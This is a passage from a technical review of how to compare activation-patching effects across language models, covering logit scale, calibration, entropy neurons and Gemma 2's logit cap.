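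The differences between families are larger. Pythia-1b has the steepest slope in the table, 20% above the lowest, which belongs to GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. This difference is still small for a measure in log odds, but on the odds-based measure that Finlayson and colleagues used, logits 20% larger would raise a sentence's total effect from 1,000 to about 4,000.

The slope depends more on the text than on the model's size. For each model, the standard deviation of the slope across the ten books was between 0.21 and 0.27, several times the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-2. All the models were run on the same books, so the differences between models may be steadier than this variation suggests. Still, a logit scale measured on novels may be wrong for short test sentences, so a researcher who wants to correct for scale should measure it on the prompts of her own task.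 The slope also varies by position and tends to be steeper where the model is more certain about the next token. Even closely matched sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" may therefore differ somewhat in scale, in which case the scale does not cancel exactly in the recovery fraction.

Training changes the spread far more than size does. Narashiman and colleagues also measured the slope in saved checkpoints of two Pythia models, using the top 500 tokens. In Pythia-410m it rose from 0.20 before training to 1.13 after 512 steps, 1.49 after 8,000 and 1.57 at the end. Pythia-1b followed almost the same course, from 0.20 to 1.62. Raw effects could therefore differ severalfold between an early checkpoint and a finished model because of scale alone. The last 135,000 steps, however, changed the slope by only 6 to 8%.

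There is a good theoretical reason for the spread to level off while the offset keeps drifting. Training rewards a model for matching the true probabilities of the next token. If a model matched them perfectly, each logit would equal the logarithm of the true probability plus a constant. The constant could take any value, but the differences between logits would depend only on the text, so perfect models of every size would have the same spread. A larger real model may match the true probabilities more closely and so be more confident where the text is predictable, but this is no reason to expect the spread to grow in proportion to size.

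These slopes cover only the top 2,000 of about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the same line continued to the last token, the standard deviation over the whole vocabulary would be about equal to the slope, but we can't assume that it does. Narashiman and colleagues extended the line beyond the top 500 tokens and recovered the probability distribution quite accurately. This is a weak test of the remaining logits, because those tokens have so little probability that even large errors in them would hardly show. The good fit is not evidence that models have learned anything similar, since sorted random numbers from a bell curve fit a line just as well. Stollenwerk and colleagues measured the standard deviation over the whole vocabulary at five model sizes, but the models have at most 221 million parameters, and the results appear only in graphs against the learning rate. The limited direct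 evidence on spread by size counts against large differences within a family at the sizes covered, but we can infer little from it about models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Model width and output multipliers

There is also a theoretical reason to expect logits to grow with a model's width, the length of its hidden state. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the Falcon models, gives the argument for a single layer. Each output is a sum with as many terms as the model is wide, so it grows in proportion to the width if the weights stay the same size. The typical weight size settles at a value proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. A common recipe for larger models lowers the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width and leaves the weight decay unchanged. The weights then shrink only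 with the square root of the width, so the output still grows with the square root of the width.

The width rises from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1,600 in the largest. Under this rule, the logits would be 44% larger, but the measured slope is only 5% steeper. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 is older than the recipe. The argument also has a more basic weakness when applied to logits, because it assumes that the layer has no other way to adjust its scale, and the output layer can do so through the learned weights of the final normalization just before it.

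Velikanov and colleagues tested how much this matters in a model with about 500 million parameters. They varied the learning rate and weight decay of the output matrix to make its weights larger or smaller than usual. When they also fixed the final normalization weights at 1, the logit norm varied widely and the loss rose at the extremes. When they let the model learn even a single multiplier for the output, both the logit norm and the loss stayed stable. This is the best evidence here that training pulls logits towards a particular size when the model has a parameter to adjust. They switched off the z-loss, so it can't account for the result.

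They then trained 12-layer models of different widths with the same learning rate and weight decay, giving each a learnable multiplier on the output. The logit norm stayed about the same across widths, as expected if the preferred logit size does not depend on width. The multiplier shrank almost in proportion to the width, which in theory it must do to keep the logits constant. However, they measured the raw norm, which includes the offset, and the z-loss restrained the offset in these runs. The result is therefore consistent with a constant spread, but they did not measure the spread itself. Most released models also lack the learnable multipliers used here.

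Other developers choose such multipliers by hand, tuning them on a small model and then carrying them over to a larger one, often with a rule for how they should change with width. The developers of Falcon-H1, for example, tuned 12 multipliers that act when the model runs. A fixed multiplier on a model's output layer is part of the logit scale. The logits that the model returns already include it, and so does any total effect or intervention effect that a researcher calculates from them.

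The multiplier can cause errors when a researcher works directly with the unembedding matrix, for instance to calculate how much a push along the unembedding direction should change the log odds. If she leaves out a multiplier that is inversely proportional to width, she will overstate the logits of both models, by a factor four times as large in a model four times as wide. The larger model would then appear to have larger effects purely because of her calculation. She can catch this error before comparing models by checking that multiplying the final normalized state by the matrix reproduces the logits each model returns.

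## Calibration and the case for and against probability drops

A researcher comparing two models can check whether each is as confident as its accuracy warrants. If a model's logits are too widely spread for its accuracy, every effect measured in log odds is too large, and dividing the logits by a suitable constant corrects this. However, a model that predicts better has larger log odds even when it is perfectly calibrated, and the correction does not remove that difference.

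### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be the next token 80% of the time. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher runs the model on real text, notes the most likely token at each position and sorts the positions into bins by that token's probability. In each bin she compares the average probability with the share of positions where the token was right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of positions in each bin:

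ECE = sum over bins of (share of positions in the bin) × |average probability − share correct|

Suppose a tenth of all positions fall into a bin with an average probability of 0.80, and the model is right at 72% of them. This bin adds 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 to the ECE. Because of the absolute value, the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also covers only the most likely token, which may be neither of the two verbs after "The keys on the cabinet." Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for every token in the vocabulary, but nearly all of those tokens have probabilities close to zero.

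Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration by adjusting the model's temperature, τ:

p(token k) = e^(z_k/τ) / sum of all e^(z_j/τ)

A researcher fits τ by finding the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on text the model has not seen. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Mattei and Loureiro prove that exactly one value of τ minimizes it, as long as the model's top choice is wrong at least once. At that value, the model's actual loss equals its average entropy, which is the loss it would have if its own probabilities were true. A fitted τ above 1 means that the model was overconfident.

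The two losses only have to match on average, so a model that is overconfident about verbs and underconfident about names can have a fitted τ of 1. It is therefore best to fit τ on prompts like those in the experiment. This is difficult when the task is so easy that the model always ranks the right verb higher, because the cross-entropy computed over the two verbs then keeps falling as τ approaches 0, leaving no usable τ to divide by.

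### Calibration and model size

The single-token measurements here come from four sizes of GPT-2. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, computed the ECE on three collections of English text:

| Text | 124M | 355M | 774M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 1.59% | 1.74% | 1.55% | 1.29% |
| Natural Stories | 1.91% | 1.80% | 1.70% | 1.56% |
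| Brown | 1.69% | 2.27% | 1.58% | 1.56% |

The largest model has the lowest error on all three, and Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration improves with size. However, the model with 355 million parameters does worse than the smallest one on two of the three. All the errors are small, which suggests that none of these models needs much correction. The study also reports a best temperature of about 2.5, but it is best for predicting how long people take to read each word, not for calibration. Near that temperature, the ECE of the smallest GPT-2 rises to between 29 and 36%.

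Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they measured calibration over whole passages. They gave each model an opening written by a person, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens and compared its average entropy per token with its loss on the human continuation. In base models, which are not trained as assistants, the entropy was too high and kept growing as the passage got longer. A model that produces one odd token has to continue from it, so its errors accumulate.

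Cao and colleagues fitted this calibration error as a power of the number of parameters. The exponent was about −0.05 for ordinary text and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large has an error about 11% lower on text and 50% lower on code. For text, the exponents were around 0 in the older Llama 2 and Pythia families and around −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They attribute the slow improvement to rare words. However much text a model learns from, it sees some items only once, and generating one of these can disrupt the text that follows. If an item's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, their simplified theory predicts an exponent of 1/α − 1. This is close to 0 for text, where α is about 1, and −0.33 for code, where α is about 1.5. The agreement with the measured exponents is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets.

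We can infer little from these results about the choice between "is" and "are". In an agreement prompt, the model predicts one token after a fixed sentence, so errors cannot accumulate, and earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that entropy is close to the loss at the start of a passage. Cao and colleagues also found that the temperature at which the error disappears is similar for models of different sizes, so dividing the logits by that temperature would hardly change a comparison between sizes.

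### Calibration after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to damage calibration more. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy and raises its loss on human text. After tuning, the largest models had too little entropy, although this link with size did not hold in every model family.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, show that a single temperature may not fix an assistant's calibration. They tested assistants on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 47% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.298. One fitted temperature reduced the error only to 0.270, while an added network that predicts a temperature for each token reduced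 it to 0.125. The methods ranked the same way on two other assistants. Part of the network's gain came from a special loss function, since training it with two more common ones left errors of 0.149 and 0.226. All the temperatures were also fitted on general instructions, so a single temperature fitted on exam questions might have done better than 0.270. Even so, a researcher comparing a base model with its assistant version shouldn't assume that their logits differ by one constant factor.

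All these figures concern token probabilities, the only probabilities used to calculate an intervention effect. An assistant may also write "I am 90% sure", and researchers can check how often such statements are right. But that 90% is part of the generated text, and the model may have given its answer a quite different probability.

### What a fitted temperature corrects

Suppose a small model picks the right verb in 90% of sentences and always gives its choice a probability of 0.90 and the other verb 0.10. A large model picks the right verb in 99% of sentences and always gives its choice 0.99 and the other verb 0.01. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a fitted temperature of 1. But the logit difference between the chosen verb and the other verb is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the small model and ln 99 ≈ 4.6 for the large one. The large model's logit difference is about twice as large only because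 the model is better at the task.

The table adds a copy of the small model with every logit doubled. In each model, the corrupted run's logit difference is the negative of the clean run's, so the total effect is twice the clean logit difference. A patch restores a quarter of the total effect.

| | Right verb chosen | Stated probability | Clean logit difference | Effect of the patch | Fitted temperature | Effect divided by temperature | Share of total effect |
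|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90% | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 25% |
| Small model, logits doubled | 90% | 0.988 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 25% |
| Large model | 99% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 25% |

The doubled copy has the same raw effect as the large model. Dividing by the temperature correctly makes the copy's effect match the small model's. The large model's effect is still twice the small model's, because its larger logit difference reflects accuracy rather than excess confidence. Only the share is the same for all three models, so a researcher who uses shares doesn't need the temperature.

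A fitted temperature can still show how much of a gap between two raw effects is due to miscalibration. For GPT-2 models, the small errors that Liu and colleagues measured suggest that miscalibration usually accounts for little of the gap. It could account for a good deal more in assistants.

### Probability differences

Many researchers avoid logits altogether and report how much an intervention changes a probability. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Patching*, where they look for the parts of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m responsible for twelve tasks. Alongside the logit difference, they report the probability of the right token minus that of the wrong one. This measure always lies between −1 and 1, so a single prompt with an extreme value can't dominate an average. They also consider it easier to compare across prompts than the logit difference.

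Probabilities also describe what a model would output. If "are" and "is" have probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00001, the log odds between them are about 3, but an intervention that swaps the two probabilities will almost never change the generated text. Probability is the right quantity for measuring how often a model will produce a harmful answer.

Probabilities can also be summed across tokens, which would make no sense for logits. Many verbs could follow "The songs the ministers admire", for example, and Zhang and colleagues sum the probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural forms. A researcher can take the log odds of the two sums, but this measure no longer scales exactly with the logits. If two plural verbs have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and one singular verb has 0.1, the odds are 4 and the log odds 1.4. Doubling the logits squares the ratios between the tokens' probabilities,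 so the odds become 10 and the log odds 2.3, rather than the 2.8 that exact scaling would give. So no measure keeps all the advantages of the simple logit difference for tasks with many right answers.

Probability drops are still unsuitable for comparing a mechanism across models. Probabilities saturate near 0 and 1, so the drop depends heavily on where the model started. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 in both the small and the large model above, dividing the odds by 7.4 in each. The probability of the right verb falls from 90% to 55% in the small model but only from 99% to 93% in the large one. The drops also differ if the ablation removes an equal share of each model's total effect. Removing a quarter lowers the probability by 15 points in the small model and 8 in the large one. Both models are calibrated here, so overconfidence doesn't explain the discrepancy. A researcher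 who relied on probability drops could wrongly conclude that larger models depend less on the component, when the drops are smaller only because those models are better at the task.

The probability difference also depends on how much probability goes to tokens other than the two being compared. If "are" is 20 times as probable as "is", the difference is 0.81 when the two verbs share 90% of the probability and 0.09 when they share 10%, while the logit difference stays at 3. The claim that probability differences are easier to compare across prompts therefore holds for questions about output but not for questions about the preference between two verbs.

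Studies that report probabilities can avoid most of these problems by giving the probabilities of both tokens before and after the intervention. Readers can then calculate the change in log odds, which they can't do from the probability drop alone.

### Interventions that change confidence

When an intervention makes a model more or less confident, the logit difference changes even if the intervention has nothing to do with the choice between the two tokens.

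*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, that work this way. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. An entropy neuron's vector is unusually large but barely affects the logits directly, because it points in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero (about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 small). The vector still makes the final hidden state longer, and the final normalization divides by the state's size, so everything else in the state shrinks.

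Suppose the final hidden state has a norm of 10 and the logit for "are" is 3 higher than the logit for "is". An entropy neuron adds a component of norm 7.5 at right angles to the state, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The norm becomes √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so the normalization shrinks the original state, and with it every logit difference, to 80% of its former size. The difference between "are" and "is" falls to 2.4 and the odds fall from about 20:1 to 11:1, the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25.

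To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalization responding as usual and once with its divisor held at the value from the original run. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found such neurons in several other models, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but the effects varied. The same ablation could therefore change one model's confidence but not another's.

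An intervention can also have this effect indirectly, by changing an entropy neuron's input. When a text repeats itself, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the same continuation, which makes the model very confident. In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron becomes more active during the repetition and reduces that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads in layers 5 and 6 brought the activation most of the way back to its level before the repetition. Disabling these heads to study copying therefore also changes the temperature of the model's predictions.

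The same method of holding the divisor fixed can separate the two kinds of effect in a patching experiment:

1. Save the size by which the final normalization divides in the clean run.
2. Run the intervention and record the logit difference as usual.
3. Recompute the logits of the intervened run using the saved size, and record the logit difference again.

Suppose two interventions each lower the logit difference between two verbs from 3 to 2.4. The first acts only through an entropy neuron and raises the size that the normalization divides by from 10 to 12.5. Recomputing the logits with a size of 10 brings the difference back to 3, so this intervention had no effect specific to the two verbs. The second removes information about the subject's number and leaves the size at 10, so the recomputed difference is still 2.4 and the whole effect is specific to the verbs. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the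 normalization also adds a fixed vector after dividing, which the researcher must leave unscaled. To compute a recovery fraction, she should use the same saved size in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The recomputed logits don't describe what the model would output, so it makes sense to report the logits with and without this correction.

This check catches only changes that pass through the final normalization. A more general check is to measure the logit differences between unrelated pairs of tokens, such as "in" and "on". If an intervention reduces most logit differences to about 80% of their clean values but reduces the one between "are" and "is" from 3 to 1.2, the general loss of confidence explains the fall from 3 to 2.4, and the further fall to 1.2 is specific to the verbs.

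Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Such a neuron moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words, and holding the divisor fixed does not remove its effect. If "is" is more common than "are", the neuron can shift the preference between them without carrying any information about the subject. A shift towards "is" raises the preference for the right verb after singular subjects and lowers it after plural ones, so averaging over equal numbers of both largely cancels the effect on the measured preference.

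## A controlled test of Gemma 2's logit cap

Interventions that reach an entropy neuron change a model's logit scale as a side effect. In Gemma 2, the scale also depends on the logits themselves, because the model compresses each one into the range from −30 to 30 just before the softmax. Researchers can turn off this cap without changing the rest of the model to test how much this one difference in the output function matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in the 9-billion-parameter model. Their predictions of intervention effects had been less accurate for Gemma 2 than for other model families, and they found that the cap caused most of the difference.

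### How the cap compresses logits

*Gemma 2* gives the function as

capped logit = 30 · tanh(o / 30)

where o is the raw logit, the value before the cap. The function tanh is S-shaped. It roughly equals its input near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. The slope of the capped logit is 1 − tanh²(o/30), which is the share of a small change in the raw logit that survives the cap.

| Raw logit | Capped logit | Slope |
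|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 22.8 | 0.42 |
| 42 | 26.6 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 28.9 | 0.07 |

Increasing a raw logit by one unit therefore raises the capped logit by about 0.79 when the raw logit is 15, but by about 0.22 when it is 42. Negative logits behave the same way with the sign reversed.

Gemma 2 also caps the scores inside its attention layers, at 50. Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested such a cap in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* and described it as an adaptive form of temperature control. That description also fits the cap on the final logits, which shrinks small differences as much as a temperature of 4.6 would around a raw logit of 42, and as much as a temperature of 1.3 would around 15. Developers accept this distortion because capping helps keep training stable. In Rybakov and colleagues' 830-million-parameter model, training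 worked at a learning rate of 0.04 with the attention cap but broke down at 0.008 without it.

### Why centring the raw logits changes the output

Adding the same constant to every raw logit doesn't change the probabilities in a model without a cap, but it does in Gemma 2. Suppose "are" has a raw logit of 14 and "is" has 11. The cap turns these into 13.1 and 10.5, so the log odds are 2.5 and "are" is about 13 times as probable as "is". If we add 28 to every raw logit, the two become 42 and 39, which the cap turns into 26.6 and 25.9. The log odds fall to 0.7, and "are" is only twice as probable as "is".

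Subtracting the mean raw logit changes Gemma 2's predictions for the same reason. So does subtracting the average row from the unembedding matrix, although this is a good way to avoid rounding errors in Pythia. Subtracting the mean of the capped logits doesn't change the predictions, because the softmax acts on those logits directly.

This matters in practice because some software centres weights automatically when it loads a model. In TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use for patching experiments, the older HookedTransformer interface centres weights by default, whereas version 3 keeps the released weights by default. Researchers using Gemma 2 should check that the unembedding matrix has not been centred by comparing the loaded model's probabilities for a few sentences with those of the released model.

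### Removing the cap from Gemma-2-9B

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the model on the same sentence pairs with and without the cap. The weights and hidden states were identical, so only the final logits differed. The raw logits were large enough for the cap to have a substantial effect. Halfway between the two runs' final hidden states, the raw logits of the two answers had a median size of about 42, or 1.4 times the cap value. At that size, the cap reduces a small change in a logit to less than a quarter of its original size.

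The experiment tests first-order predictions, which assume that the log odds change at a constant rate as the hidden state moves from one run's value to the other's. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this rate at a single state, the halfway point, and multiplied it by the size of the move. Replacing the entire final hidden state produces exactly the total effect T, so the prediction's error is easy to measure. They also predicted the largest effect possible from copying only one direction of the state, which can exceed T, and compared this predicted maximum with the effects of directions they had trained.

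The table gives medians over Gemma 2's tasks, except in the second row, which gives a share of tasks. The comparison models are Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

| Measure | With the cap | Without it | Other three families | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the predicted total effect, relative to T | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 | 100% |
| Share of tasks where a trained direction beat the predicted maximum | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
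| Error when one angle is used to estimate the predicted maximum (log scale) | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 | 74.5% |
| Agreement between sentence pairs on the direction that favours one answer | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 | 99.6% |
| Relative error of the predicted effect of copying only that direction | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.027–0.038 | 100% |

The agreement between directions is the easiest result to explain. It averages 0.98, which is much further below 1 than in the other families. Without a cap, the unembedding direction for "are" against "is" is practically the same in every sentence. With the cap, the cap's slope at each verb's raw logit multiplies that verb's row of the unembedding matrix. If "are" has a raw logit of 42 and "is" has 30, the slopes are 0.22 and 0.42, so the row for "is" counts about twice as much. The logits vary between sentences, so the direction does too.

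The third row gives the angle between this shared direction and the average change in the hidden state. If the direction is the same in every pair, this angle alone determines how far the predicted maximum exceeds the predicted total effect. Removing the cap closed only three quarters of the gap on this measure, so Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most, but not all, of Gemma 2's difference to the cap.

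Errors for an individual task could be much larger than these medians. In the main sample of 71 tasks, the largest effect found by direct search significantly exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 tasks with the cap and in none without it. With the cap, the median ratio of the largest effect found to the predicted maximum was 1.26. In the thirteen models without a cap, this ratio never exceeded 1.02.

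### How the normalization and the cap combine

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer what they call an exploratory explanation for the errors. The point halfway between two hidden states of similar length is shorter than either of them. The final normalization divides by this smaller length, so the logits there are larger than the average of those at the two ends. In Gemma 2, the median excess was 0.042 times the cap value, or about 1.3 raw units.

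Such a small shift would do little harm without a cap, but with the cap it moves the halfway point to a flatter part of the curve, so the rate measured there is too low for the path as a whole. For example, a logit might be 42 at the halfway point and move by 9.9 in total, the median distance in their data. If its values at the two ends also averaged 42, the cap would reduce this move to 2.17, and the slope at 42 would predict 2.14, an error of only 1.2%. If the two ends averaged 40.7 instead, the capped logit would move by 2.33, which is 9% more than the prediction.

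The measurements show the same pattern. The cap alone raised the true total effect above its first-order prediction by a median of about 15%. Had the normalization not bent the path, the figure would have been 3%. The cap's contribution can exceed the total error of 6% in the table because other errors may partly offset it, and because the 15% comes from a subset of 57 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that, when the two logits move towards the new answer, the cap cannot lower the true effect relative to the prediction if two conditions hold. Each raw logit must stay beyond about 20 on the same side of zero, where the curve's slope falls more and more slowly, and the normalization must bend the path outwards. In the median task, both conditions held in 96% of cases.

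The explanation is incomplete, though. For the largest effect of a single direction, the cap widened the gap between the true and predicted values by about 30%, roughly twice as much as for the total effect, and they have not worked out what causes the rest. The gap widened most in tasks whose logits the cap compressed most, with a rank correlation of 0.88 over the 57 tasks. The size of the raw logits on a task can therefore give a researcher a fair idea of how far to trust first-order predictions for it.

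### Which effects the test covers

Ordinary patching experiments don't have these errors, because the researcher runs the model to the end and measures the log odds. The result matters most for attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of every patch from the rate of change in the unpatched run. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's analysis, when each sentence pair is used in both directions and the entire final hidden state is replaced, its error is about twice that of the halfway estimate and has the opposite sign. A researcher who uses attribution patching to compare Gemma 2 with Llama could therefore find a difference that exact patching would not show.

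The experiment also covers only one model and only interventions on the final hidden state. It can't show how much the cap changes the apparent importance of an attention head in layer 10, for example, or whether Gemma 2 uses the same mechanism as the other families.

Omitting the start-of-text token can distort the measured effects far more than the cap does. Gemma 2 is designed for prompts that begin with this token, but many published test sentences lack it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested two sets of sentences about who gave something to whom. Without the token, the total effects were −15.2 and −14.6, meaning that the model named the wrong person. With the token, they were between 10.7 and 12.9.

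### Capped logits, raw logits or both

Gemma 2 applies the softmax to the capped logits, so the difference between two tokens' capped logits is the model's actual log odds. If "are" has a raw logit of 42 and "is" has 30, the raw difference of 12 would correspond to odds of about 160,000 to 1. The capped difference is 3.7, so the actual odds are 41 to 1. Claims about Gemma 2's behaviour therefore have to use capped logits, as do comparisons of its log odds with those of a model that has no cap.

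Raw logits are better suited to questions about the unembedding matrix. With the normalization's divisor held fixed, a researcher can work out how much each attention head adds to the difference between "are" and "is". The capped difference does not split up in this way, because the effect of each contribution depends on all the others. But equal contributions to the raw difference can have quite unequal effects on the output:

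| Intervention | Change in raw difference | Change in log odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "are" from 42 to 45 | 3 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Lower "is" from 30 to 27 | 3 | 1.36 | 3.9 |

Here, a head that suppresses the wrong verb has more than twice the effect of one that promotes the right verb, although their raw contributions are equal.

Shares of the total effect also differ, since the scale is no longer constant across runs. Suppose the other sentence swaps the two logits, giving "are" 30 and "is" 42. Lowering "are" from 42 to 36 is then 25% of the total effect in raw logits but 21% in capped ones, while raising "is" from 30 to 36 is 25% in raw logits but 29% in capped ones. The differences are small here, but a researcher should at least measure the effect and the total effect either both before the cap or both after it.

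When comparing families, it is best to report both capped and raw results. The capped result is the main one, because Gemma 2's capped logits go straight into the softmax, as the other families' logits do. If Gemma 2 differs from the other families in capped logits but not in raw ones, the cap is a likely explanation. A difference only in raw logits is harder to interpret. Gemma 2 learned its raw logits with the cap in place, so removing the cap would make the model far too confident, and its raw log odds are not those of a Gemma 2 trained without a cap.

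### Recovering raw logits from capped ones

A researcher who has saved only the capped logits can invert the function. For a capped logit c,

o = 15 · ln((30 + c) / (30 − c))

The inversion multiplies any rounding error in c by one over the slope, which is 4.6 at a raw logit of 42 and 14 at 60. This hardly matters in 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the recovered values come in steps of about 0.6 near 42 and 1.8 near 60. Above a raw logit of about 103 in bfloat16, or about 270 in 32-bit numbers, the capped value rounds to exactly 30 and the formula gives infinity.

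The inversion can't be done from log-probabilities alone, because they determine the capped logits only up to a common constant and the formula requires the actual values. It is safer to skip the inversion, save the normalized final hidden state, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix in 32-bit precision.

### Training with and without a cap

Finding out how a cap affects a model's logits during training requires training models with and without it. Lau and Su (2026) did this in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, using 1.1-billion-parameter models that follow the design of Gemma 3, each trained on 7.4 billion tokens. They used four combinations of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, and switched off the attention cap in every run.

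Two of the combinations use AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for the output matrix. The other two use RowNormM and HybridPolarGradM, methods that Lau and Su developed, which keep the common offset from drifting by removing the average row from every update. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary, and the offset is calculated from the difference between the raw and centred sizes that Lau and Su report.

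| Optimizer of the output matrix | Spread without / with cap | Offset without / with cap | Loss without / with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RowNormM | 4.5 / 6.5 | under 0.1 / under 0.1 | 2.728 / 2.720 |
| HybridPolarGradM | 2.1 / 6.3 | under 0.1 / under 0.1 | 2.716 / 2.707 |
| AdamW, with RowNormM for the input embeddings | 2.6 / 2.2 | 20.0 / 3.0 | 2.756 / 2.753 |
| AdamW, with HybridPolarGradM for the input embeddings | 3.3 / 2.4 | 6.2 / 2.3 | 2.769 / 2.764 |

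In both AdamW settings, the offset is much smaller with the cap. This makes sense because a large offset would push all the logits onto the flat part of the curve, making likely tokens harder to tell from unlikely ones, so training should tend to keep the offset small. Lau and Su note that adding the same amount to every logit before the cap can change the model's output probabilities.

The cap's effect on the spread is less consistent. With the cap, the spread was three times as large under HybridPolarGradM but about a quarter smaller in the corresponding AdamW setting, so no fixed factor converts a capped model's logits into an uncapped model's. Even without a cap, RowNormM produced more than twice the spread of HybridPolarGradM at nearly the same loss. Training evidently constrains the spread over the whole vocabulary only loosely, since most of the 262,144 tokens have almost no probability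 in any given context.

Lau and Su define the spread in terms of logits before the cap, but some of these statistics may describe capped logits. The largest logarithm of the softmax denominator, another statistic in the same set, lies between 30.8 and 32.9 in all four capped runs, and logits limited to 30 would produce values in that range. The loss was 0.003 to 0.009 lower with the cap in every setting. Similar runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.003, so the smallest of these gains could be chance.

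A Gemma 3 design can be trained with or without a final logit cap, so you can't reliably tell from the family name whether a model has one. Before adding a later Gemma model to a comparison, a researcher should check the configuration file published with the weights. She can confirm the setting by comparing the model's logits with the product of the normalized final hidden state and the unembedding matrix. If they match only after she applies the tanh function to the product, the model has a cap, and she needs to decide whether to measure effects before or after it.

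## How recovery scores change with the method

Gemma 2's cap forces researchers to decide where to measure an effect. With every model, they must also decide how to corrupt the prompt, which states to overwrite and with what values, and how to average over prompts. Several studies have varied only these choices while keeping the model fixed. In one, the same heads in GPT-2 small restored 104% of the logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt and 49% with another. A gap that large between two models would look like good evidence that they work differently.

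### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2 XL

In 2022, Meng and colleagues argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". They had patched the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and measured the probability of the right answer. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran a similar experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, using two output measures. They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with another one ("The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to its token vectors. They patched five neighbouring layers at a time and added up the effects at each token. The table gives the total effect at the last token of the subject, divided by the total at its middle tokens.

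| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The two measures rank the positions differently when random noise is used to corrupt the prompt. If the subject is replaced with another one instead, both measures rank the last token higher, but it looks dominant only when measured by probability.

This could be because probability does not rise linearly with log odds. Suppose the log odds of the right answer over its competitor start at -5. A patch that adds 1 to the log odds raises the right answer's probability by 1.1 percentage points, and a patch that adds 3 raises it by about 11. The second patch has three times the effect in log odds but about ten times the effect in probability. Measuring probability therefore favours a position with a few strong effects over one with many weak effects.

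Saturation near 0 is also why probability missed one of the two harmful heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, so a harmful head had to score below −0.027. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so even a head that removed all of it would have scored −0.03. The missed head scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while the logit difference could still detect them. A researcher who measures probability might therefore find harmful heads in a model with a flatter output distribution and miss them in one with a sharper distribution.

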